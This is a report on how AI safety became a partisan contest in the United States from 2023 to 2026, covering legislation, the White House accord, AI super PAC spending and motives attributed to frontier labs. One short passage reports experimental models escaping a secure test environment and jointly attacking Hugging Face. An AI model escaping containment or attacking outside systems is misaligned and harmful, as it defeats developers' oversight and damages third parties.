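# The politicisation of AI safety decisions: perceived motives, trust in frontier labs and expert agreement

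## How did AI safety become a political contest?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Donald Trump on checks for their most powerful AI systems. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, signed it and told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to the president's leadership. Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) that Sacks treated the job as done.

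Frontier labs are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A safety decision is a choice that a lab or government justifies by citing risk, such as withholding a model, pausing training, limiting how a model is used or changing a safety policy. It counts as a safety decision whether or not the justification is sincere. Outsiders seldom see the test results and internal arguments behind a safety decision, so many of them judge it by its perceived motive, which is the reason they believe it was made, whether or not they are right.

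A question becomes politicised when people come to treat it as a contest between political or cultural camps. Politicisation differs from polarisation, which has two forms. Issue polarisation is the divergence of opposing groups' views, which can be measured as the gap between, say, Democratic and Republican support for a law. Affective polarisation is the growing dislike of each group for the other, which surveys usually measure by asking people how warmly they feel towards their own party and the rival one. Politicians can fight over a question on which their voters mostly agree, so evidence that a question is politicised does not show that the public is polarised.

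Expert consensus means broad agreement among qualified specialists. It may concern facts (can this model break into a computer network unaided?), probabilities (how likely is a catastrophe in the next ten years?) or policy (should a government license large training runs?). Specialists can agree on the facts and still disagree about probabilities and policy.

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. This describes the public's position towards a frontier lab fairly well. In the model, people judge whether a party deserves trust by its ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in the matter at hand. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence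 to principles that the person who trusts finds acceptable, which includes keeping one's word and acting consistently with what one says.

Suspicion about a lab's motives first damages trust in its benevolence. Someone who thinks that a lab held back a model to impress investors thinks that it was serving itself. If the lab gave safety as its reason, they also doubt its integrity, because that reason now looks false. They still trust its ability, perhaps even more than before. For example, in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data firm PitchBook, says that the labs' calls for caution help them court investors and keep out smaller competitors. He calls the strategy "genius". More proof of the labs' technical skill would do little to change this view.

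### The first quarrels, 2023

Researchers had written about catastrophic risk from AI for decades, but two short public statements in 2023 brought the subject into newspapers and legislatures. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter. Its signatories, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, asked every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed again, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

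From the beginning, some of the people who warned of the danger were also building the systems, which gave critics a reason to question their motives. The first to do so came from within the study of AI. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had together written a much-cited 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, answered the March letter within days. They spoke for AI ethics, the study of harms that AI already does, such as discrimination by automated systems. They argued that talk of imagined future minds drew attention away from exploited data workers, the taking of other people's work as training material and the concentration of power in a few companies. They also argued that such talk served as advertising, because saying a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful.

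Many safety researchers replied that a government can regulate both kinds of harm, and that a risk can be real even if a company finds it useful to mention. The dispute was never fully settled, and in 2026 Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a similar complaint in the Los Angeles Times. "Once again we're talking about existential risk," she said, arguing that military systems that already kill people got less attention.

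Another reaction came from people who wanted AI to develop faster. Effective accelerationism, a loose online movement that began around 2022, held that technological progress is the main source of human welfare and that attempts to slow AI are themselves the danger. In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which argued that slowing AI would cause deaths that the technology could have prevented. Its list of enemy ideas included both existential risk and tech ethics. The two research communities that had spent the spring arguing with each other now had a common opponent, who saw little difference between them.

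An early case of outsiders interpreting a decision by its suspected motive came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within a week, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Many commentators described a battle between cautious and commercial factions, although the board's only stated reason was that Altman had not been consistently candid with it.

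Party politics entered the debate two weeks after Andreessen's manifesto, when President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The order also covered civil rights and discrimination by algorithms, so a party that disliked those provisions had grounds to reject all of it. In July 2024 Republicans promised in their platform to repeal the order, saying it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. Safety testing of frontier models had hardly been a partisan issue before then.

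### From Sacramento to Paris, 2024–2025

The first large legislative fight took place in California, and it did not follow party lines. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote SB 1047 to cover models that took more than $100 million and more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the means to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

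OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several, and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Investors and founders of small companies argued that liability would deter people from releasing models for others to modify. Nancy Pelosi, the most senior Democrat in California's congressional delegation, opposed the bill, while Musk, who by then supported Trump, backed it. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that a model's cost doesn't reliably show how dangerous it is, since a small model used in a hospital or a power grid may do more harm than a large one that writes emails. A year later he signed a less strict bill by Wiener that mainly required disclosure.

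Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Three weeks later Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He also warned that when a large, established company asks for safety regulation, a government should ask whether the rule would benefit the public or the company. The American government now openly shared the suspicion of the labs that academic critics and investors had expressed, and applied it to any lab that asked for rules, whatever its reasons.

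Britain and the United States both dropped the word "safety" from the names of their government AI institutes. In the same week as the Paris speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and ministers said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Announcing the change, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security. Both bodies continued to test frontier models, which suggests that the names changed more because of the word's political associations than because of a change in the work.

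In July 2025 Trump signed an order on "woke AI" that required federal agencies to buy only language models that met the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. He singled out diversity, equity and inclusion as the ideology to keep out. The order concerned chatbots' answers about race, sex and history, which have little to do with pandemics or loss of control. But the same companies handled both issues, often through the same teams and under the heading of safety, so a conservative who had resented content moderation on social media could easily confuse the two.

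By October the dispute had become personal. Sacks accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that Clark was scaring the public to bend the rules in his company's favour. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought that Clark and Amodei were sincere and that the two sides disagreed about where the technology was going. Early in 2026 Anthropic also fell out with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models.

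### Rival committees

Campaign money entered the contest in August 2025, when investors and executives who wanted light federal rules launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These committees can raise and spend unlimited money on American elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The founders copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's committee, which had spent part of a very large fund punishing a few hostile candidates and the rest supporting friendly ones in both parties. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) reports that one affiliate of Leading the Future supports Democrats, another supports Republicans, and a non-profit arm can pay for issue advertisements without disclosing its donors. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million between them. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz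 gave $12.5 million each in 2025.

Public First, the rival network, wants stricter rules, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* names Amodei and Anthropic among its funders. Leaders of two frontier labs were therefore funding opposite sides. Anyone who counts Brockman's money as evidence of self-interest has to count Amodei's the same way. HR NEWS says the campaign for stricter rules has its own transparency problem.

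The networks opposed each other directly in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June 2026. Alex Bores, the state legislator behind New York's AI law, was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit, and he lost. The victory also cost Leading the Future donations. OpenAI employees protested so strongly that Brockman withdrew a second planned gift of $25 million, and in October Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, let it be known that he would not give again.

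Both sides then largely stayed out of contested general elections. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, examined federal election records and found that the two largest networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to HR NEWS's summary of his analysis.

Estimates of the AI committees' final spending differ. Public First says it spent more than $63 million, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, for a total of about $117 million. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives $250 million for crypto and AI super PACs combined, including $170 million for crypto, which leaves about $80 million for AI. Public First's figure is self-reported, which may explain part of the difference. By either estimate, the AI committees spent a lot for single-issue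 groups, but far less than Musk, who personally put more than $445 million into the election.

### The "hoax" and the accord

Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that experimental models had escaped a supposedly secure test environment, reached the internet and worked together to attack Hugging Face, a site where developers store code. In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned and accused his employer and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. On 12 September, Amodei called on AI companies to slow development. Altman and Musk, who rarely agree, supported him.

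Trump responded on Monday 14 September with a series of posts on his network Truth Social. He called warnings that AI might destroy humanity a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He accused Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'" and argued that the United States could not afford to lose a technological race with China, according to NDTV's *SICK Conspiracy*. In other posts, quoted in Gulf News' *‘I am the hoax buster’*, he said the warnings were wilder than the "Global Warming Scam" and the investigation of his campaign's links to Russia. Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax* adds that he blamed Democrats for spreading fear of AI and described worries about data centres as part of the same effort.

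Political scientists call this an elite cue, in which a prominent figure tells followers which position their side takes. The comparison with climate change was probably a stronger cue than the word "hoax", because climate is the best-known American example of a scientific question that became a marker of party identity. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, gave reporters a milder version. He said Trump was rejecting only the claim that everybody will be dead in ten years, according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*, a hostile account from a left-leaning outlet. That position is much narrower than the one Trump expressed, and plenty of safety researchers would accept it.

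Trump also asked why AI companies would want regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". This is hard to reconcile with Sacks's charge, eleven months earlier, that the labs wanted regulation in order to get rich. Sacks might answer that a rule can ruin small companies and spare large ones, but Trump was writing about the large ones. Both men believed that the labs' stated reason for wanting regulation was not the real one.

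Fifteen days after the "hoax" posts Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed with him, and Brockman signed for OpenAI. The chiefs of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon were at the meeting but did not sign, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports. The text fills one page and sets out four layers of control:

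1. Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and sees that the company fixes any fault.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls from outside.
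4. An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no legal force, although it allows for later "laws or regulations". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the third layer neither appoints a common auditor nor sets a method of testing. A company can pick its own third-party evaluator, the outside organisation that tests its models or checks its safety claims, and the two can agree on what to examine. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the government's testing centre, had already raised this concern about the labs' own proposals in the Los Angeles Times, where he doubted that evaluators inside a lab would get real access without losing their independence.

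The accord can be reconciled with the "hoax" posts. Trump had rejected regulation and the people who asked for it, and the companies' promise to police themselves let him respond to the summer's incidents without conceding anything to either. On the same day, he ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allows.

### The midterms of November 2026

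Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. According to The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026), by the next day they held 54 Senate seats, with two races uncalled, and had flipped seats in Texas, Kansas and South Carolina.

AI played a part in this, but it was not the main factor. In the poll reported in the Associated Press' *Democrats win the US House and Senate*, roughly half of voters named government corruption and the cost of living as "crucial" to their choice, more than named AI data centres. In the NBC News exit poll, 23 percent of voters called data centres "crucial", another 33 percent called them a "major" factor, and 76 percent would oppose a new one in their community. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* gives these figures for data centres alone. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* adds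 the 23 and 33 percent together and applies the total to "AI and data centers", which makes the result sound like a judgement on AI itself.

People dislike data centres for reasons that have little to do with rogue models. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August 2026 survey that asked 1,000 adults to explain their opposition in their own words. Environmental damage came up in 28 percent of answers, quality of life in 15 percent, general distrust of AI and its makers in 13 percent and utility bills in 10 percent. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now heads the Alliance for Secure AI, thinks that data centres stand for a wider fear of losing jobs and livelihoods to AI. He may be right, since two-thirds of voters told NBC that AI will harm society more than help it. Still, a vote against a data centre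 is weak evidence that the voter wants safety tests on frontier models.

The same researchers found that opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democratic candidates, after allowing for party, ideology and demographic traits. They take this as a sign that the issue helped Democrats. But Democratic candidates campaigned against data centres, so they may have persuaded people who already meant to vote for them to oppose the centres.

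Both AI networks claimed success. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates Public First supported won, including Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law. Leading the Future had 41 winners out of 48, but many of these ran in safe seats, where the money made no difference. White describes how crypto committees use such races to improve their win rate, and the AI committees appear to have done the same. Most of Leading the Future's candidates in competitive races lost. The heaviest defeat was that of Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points. NDTV Profit puts the network's spending on her at more than $4.1 million, while *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) gives $4.8 million and attributes it to a closely linked committee.

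Republicans lost nearly everywhere, including places where AI committees spent nothing, and Bores had already lost a race in which the industry's opponents outspent it. Neither her defeat nor the overall result should therefore be treated as a referendum on AI money. The election more clearly affected what politicians believe. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress will now fear voters on this issue more than they fear the industry's committees. Democrats on the left of the party promised to subpoena technology executives. Jesse Hunt, the spokesman for Leading the Future, replied that no AI regulation can pass the Senate without 60 votes, and Trump had already promised to veto Democratic bills.

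### Camps that do not match the parties

Support for restricting AI crosses party lines. Shortly before Trump's "hoax" posts, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, both progressives, proposed a law that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules, and would permanently ban "superintelligent" systems able to outthink people and resist being switched off. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, fought a Republican plan in 2025 to stop the states from regulating AI. In October of that year he signed a public statement, also signed by Hinton and Bengio, that called for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

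Sanders and Bannon support a similar policy for different reasons. Sanders talks about billionaires, jobs and the warnings of industry insiders. Bannon objects from a nationalist populism that regards Silicon Valley as a rival elite. Both distrust the AI companies, which may be enough for them to campaign together against something but may not be enough for them to agree on who should regulate and how.

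Some voters seem to share the combination. The polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar proposal. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 72 percent of Democrats, 70 percent of independents and 63 percent of Republicans supported it. These figures may overstate support, because the pollster is also progressive and a single question about a pause "until guardrails are set up" encourages people to agree. The wording is less likely to explain the small gap between the parties, since it would tend to raise support in both. In the August survey, the parties differed more on local data centres, but majorities of both opposed them (76 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans).

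Republican officials have taken different positions on AI. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had wanted his state to be the "epicenter of AI development", but he announced a halt to data centre permits months before the election, which he lost. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then came out in favour of the kind of state AI rules that its donors oppose. Public First supported Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear risks.

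Democrats are also divided, as Newsom's 2024 veto showed. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat whom Leading the Future has supported with nearly $600,000, speaks of "preserving American innovation and competitiveness", language that most Republicans in the White House would accept.

### What is American about it

Debate about AI in Britain and the European Union has been much less partisan over the same years. In Britain a Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, founded the AI Safety Institute and hosted the first international summit on AI safety in November 2023. Labour took office the next summer, having promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. It kept the institute under a new name and delayed the promised bill throughout 2025. Neither party treated the institute as a symbol of the other side. The loudest parliamentary fight over AI in 2025 was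 about copyright, with musicians, writers and members of the House of Lords opposing the government.

National industrial interests divided Europeans over AI regulation more than party did. The European Parliament adopted the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with support from most groups on the left and right. The Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in Wiener's California bill. The strongest resistance came in autumn 2023 from the governments of France, Germany and Italy, which did not want binding rules to burden young European model developers such as Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Later complaints have mostly been about cost and competitiveness.

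Parts of the American story were repeated elsewhere. British ministers dropped the word "safety" at almost the same time as Washington, and Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's closing declaration. Governments everywhere fear falling behind. But no European head of government had called the danger a hoax by September 2026, when Euronews' *Enter the hoax buster* (2026) contrasted Trump's dismissal with worry in Europe and China. Around the same time, according to Gulf News, the UN's human rights chief called for urgent action by countries and companies, and China's minister of state security warned that AI endangered the country's national security.

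The campaign spending is even harder to reproduce abroad. British law caps what parties, candidates and outside groups may spend on a national campaign, and the cap for an outside group is far below what either AI network spent on the Manhattan congressional primary alone.

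## What motives do people attribute to the labs, and how strong is each case?

People who, like Trump and Sacks, doubt the labs' stated reasons disagree about the real ones. Some think the labs want to shut out competitors. Others think the labs' talk of danger is advertising, serves a political ideology, or distracts from harms they already cause. The labs say they are sincere, and some of their harshest critics agree.

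### Regulatory capture

The idea of regulatory capture long predates AI. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. In a Townhall column, the conservative broadcaster Erick Erickson gives the airlines as an example, writing that the Civil Aeronautics Board never approved a new major long-distance airline, or trunk carrier, in 40 years.

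When Sacks made the charge against Anthropic in October 2025, he was objecting mainly to its support for SB 53, the disclosure law Newsom had just signed. No other major AI company openly backed the law, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026) reports that Sacks argued in August 2026 that rich industry groups often persuade governments to write the rules they want. In September Amodei proposed in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that the labs slow down together, and Sacks accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law to "form a cartel".

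Erickson also argues that an audit is a fixed cost, which a large company can absorb more easily than a start-up can. Liability grows with the harm a product causes, so it would cost Anthropic more, and Erickson points out that Amodei's essay does not propose it.

The economics is sound, but the main proposals exempt the firms that Erickson is worried about. SB 53 leaves out any company with annual revenue below $500 million, and Amodei (2025) says in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that Anthropic suggested an early version of that exemption. In June 2026 two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a draft bill that would require an audit every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft has the same threshold.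 A start-up could therefore grow very large before it paid for its first audit. Congress could still lower the threshold later, and a new agency might turn hostile to newcomers as the airline board did.

The charge has more force when it concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify them. An op-ed in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Anthropic to a drug company that designs the approval process for generic drugs. Alexander Muse, a conservative columnist who publishes as amuse on X, explains how a law could exclude open models without mentioning them. Nobody can recall published weights or monitor their use, so a rule that required either for approval would exclude them. Revenue thresholds would not solve this, because Meta, the largest American developer of open models, could pay for any number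 of audits and still fail such a test. Responding to the general charge in August 2026, Amodei said that good rules would leave room for open models, with tests for those that approach the frontier. Whether the rules would leave that room depends on how they are drafted.

A bill that Anthropic had drafted and been showing to members of Congress became public in October 2026, when Politico obtained it. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises it. The government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster that would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington for an order. The bill would also override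 some state laws. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* adds that labs could pay their evaluators directly, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the bill's threshold was far too high, and noted that Anthropic had spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who favours strict rules, collected lawyers' reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Ketan Ramakrishnan called the bill "astonishingly bad". Charlie Bullock gave Anthropic some credit for proposing anything, but found the bill weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. He suggested an innocent reason for this, which is that those powers would be the easiest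 for a president who disliked a particular AI company to abuse.

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the threshold came from existing California law and that the company would strengthen the draft. The threshold is also less extreme than it sounds, because it refers to the risk of 50 casualties, and a court would not have to wait for them to occur. Even so, the bill is better evidence of regulatory capture than anything Sacks produced in 2025. Anthropic was asking for rules it could easily accept, as Stigler would have expected, though the bill does not show that it planned to ruin start-ups.

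### Advertising

Gebru and her colleagues first described talk of AI's dangers as advertising. Critics have since applied the charge to the labs' search for investors, and Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 gave them new material. According to Antena 3's *Şeful Anthropic neagă orice intenţie de a vedea omenirea renunţând*, a Romanian report based on the news agency AFP, the prospectus told investors that each version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, speeds up the development of the next, and that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. A week after the listing, Amodei said that it would not be safe to let Claude design its successors alone. The two statements are consistent, but Amodei was warning about much the same ability that the prospectus had presented as a reason to buy shares.

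If warnings of danger helped to sell shares, however, the labs should have grown gloomier as their listings approached, but on jobs they grew less gloomy. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, notes that Amodei had predicted that AI could eliminate half of white-collar jobs and later began to call it a multiplier of output. Altman changed his message in a similar way. Around the same time, the investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei's warnings had helped to cause the backlash against data centres, and asked him to be a more positive advocate for his industry. A warning can impress a few investors and still make it harder to build the data centres the company depends on. People who claim that the warnings are marketing therefore need evidence about the net effect, which they rarely offer.

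Reassurance can also be marketing. In November Altman said it would be a terrible sales pitch to promise people a cure for cancer if they had to live like pampered Labradors, with no control over the future. According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" for repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Others accuse Amodei of the same thing, and he knows no more about his rivals' motives than his critics know about his.

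### Ideology and shared funders

One conservative version of the ideology account holds that AI safety is censorship under a new name. The Dossier's *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence* argues that the real function of safety measures is to stop chatbots from questioning progressive views on climate, gender or elections. Its evidence is a few prompts that chatbots refuse or answer with a lecture. In October 2025 Sacks combined this complaint with the charge of regulatory capture when he accused Anthropic of using regulation to force "woke AI" on the public, as 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* describes.

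The complaint about chatbots has some basis. Amodei concedes that no model is politically balanced in every reply. He cites a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which found Anthropic's main model less biased than most competitors', although a company defending itself picks the studies that favour it. But a biased answer about gender does not show that a rule on biological weapons has a hidden political purpose. Anthropic's draft bill would let a regulator block a model only over weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, so the regulator could not use that power to make a chatbot more progressive.

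A second version concerns effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose members have long worried about AI. Critics point to funders that Anthropic shares with AI safety groups. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, worth $124 million, and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz took part. Both also give money to AI safety groups. Muse writes that in 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a charitable funder associated with Tallinn, recommended $516,000 for Encode, an advocacy group, $1.635 million for the AI Policy Institute and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts. Wilcox (2026), a software engineer writing in The Blaze, adds that Moskovitz's philanthropy helps fund the Tarbell Center, which places journalists in newsrooms to cover AI.

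Columnists are not always reliable on the details. Erickson says that Moskovitz led the 2021 round, but Anthropic's announcement at the time named Tallinn as the lead investor. Erickson also says that he had Claude write nearly all of his column, so the mistake may be the model's. Muse says his sums come from the fund's own list of recommendations. The Hindustan Times profile *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* gives no sums, but it supports the broader point that some of the money behind prominent AI safety groups comes from people connected to effective altruism.

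Shared funding is a good reason to ask whether an advocate or evaluator is independent. The same donors' links to the evaluator METR have caused a separate dispute. But shared funding is weaker evidence that the funders control what people say. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote one of the most detailed public attacks on Anthropic's record, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, accuses the labs of wasting the public's concern. They would be odd people to fund if Tallinn's money were meant to help Anthropic. A more natural explanation is that a small group of people worried about AI early, and some of them invested in a lab while others founded organisations to criticise the labs.

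### Distraction

Shoker complains, as Gebru and her colleagues did in 2023, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Her example is military AI, and the Los Angeles Times adds mass surveillance, hacking and the environmental harm from data centres. Her argument doesn't depend on bad faith, because a sincere warning could distract people as easily as a cynical one.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested part of this claim in three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports that the catastrophic headlines made people more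 worried about catastrophe but not less worried about present harms. In every condition, people cared more about the present harms. The result is more convincing because Hoes does not seem to have been trying to help the safety camp. In a post quoted in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, she called the extinction scenario "sci-fi doom".

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments measured what individuals worried about after reading a few headlines. Shoker was talking about the public debate, where, unlike worry, front-page space and committee time are limited. The experiments therefore make the psychological claim hard to defend but leave the political claim open. Biden's 2023 order dealt with both discrimination and catastrophic risk, so a government can address both, but one example doesn't show that governments usually do.

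There is also evidence that extinction does not hold the public's attention well. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raised concern about AI. They argue that campaigns built on existential risk have not produced lasting mobilisation. Ten months after they published this, a post about extinction reached well over 100 million views, so the claim may need revising, although views are not the same as mobilisation.

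Kokotajlo also accuses the labs of distraction, but from the opposite side, as someone who deeply fears catastrophe. He told the Associated Press, in a report the Los Angeles Times carried, that the labs' talk serves to "dissipate and redirect this political will". In his view, the labs' essays and promises take the place of rules that would stop them.

### Sincerity

The best evidence that lab leaders believe their warnings is that several of them gave the warnings before they had an AI company to promote, when they could expect little money from doing so. In February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Musk compared AI to summoning a demon in 2014, nine years before he started xAI. Amodei was working at Google when he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in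 AI Safety* (2016), a technical paper on how AI systems might cause accidents.

Decisions that cost a lab revenue are also evidence that its safety concerns are sincere. In 2025 Amodei said that Anthropic was the only frontier lab to refuse to sell to companies under Chinese control. People who leave the labs tend to support the sincerity account too. Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in protest, told the Wall Street Journal that he had found its safety efforts genuine, according to a Greek summary of the interview (Reporter.gr, *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*). In his resignation thread, which Yeniçağ published in Turkish (*Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*), he denied that fear of AI was a marketing trick and wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose moderate words for the press but admit their fears in private.

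Sincere concern about AI risk does not fully answer doubts about a lab's motives. Albergotti reports a debate in which the commentator Liron Shapira agreed that Anthropic's employees were truly worried but still called the company hypocritical. Shapira used the term "tractability washing" to mean that when a company known for its caution builds advanced AI, the problem looks manageable and everyone else feels free to build it too. Coxon wrote that his colleagues also understood the risks, but thought they had to build advanced AI first because nobody else would act responsibly. They may be right, but people often sincerely believe what suits them, and this belief justifies their jobs and their shares.

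Some outsiders find the labs' sincere beliefs more alarming than any sales strategy. In November 2026 Axios described an old internal Anthropic slide that called the company's vision a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Amodei said it was wrong to conclude from his views that humans should hand over their free will to AI. The slide is poor evidence of a marketing campaign because it was made for colleagues, but it offers no reassurance to people who want elected governments to make the decisions.

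### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle described how sincere and selfish motives can work together in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Many towns in the American South banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws closed their legal competitors one day a week. The two groups did not have to meet or like each other. Politicians got a respectable reason to pass the law from the Baptists and money from the bootleggers.

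The model also explains why the details of a rule matter. The Baptists care about the principle and may pay little attention to the wording, while the bootleggers watch the wording because their profits depend on it. A well-known case is the American clean-air law of 1977. Environmentalists wanted less sulphur in the air. Producers of high-sulphur coal helped to secure a rule that in effect required new power plants to clean their smoke even if they burned low-sulphur coal, which protected those producers from cleaner competitors.

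Andreessen applied Yandle's bootleggers-and-Baptists model to AI in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He cast worried researchers as the Baptists, and chief executives who would profit from a cartel of approved companies as the bootleggers. The two groups are different people in Yandle's story, but a frontier lab employs both, and one person may belong to both, such as a researcher who fears the technology and owns stock in the company that makes it.

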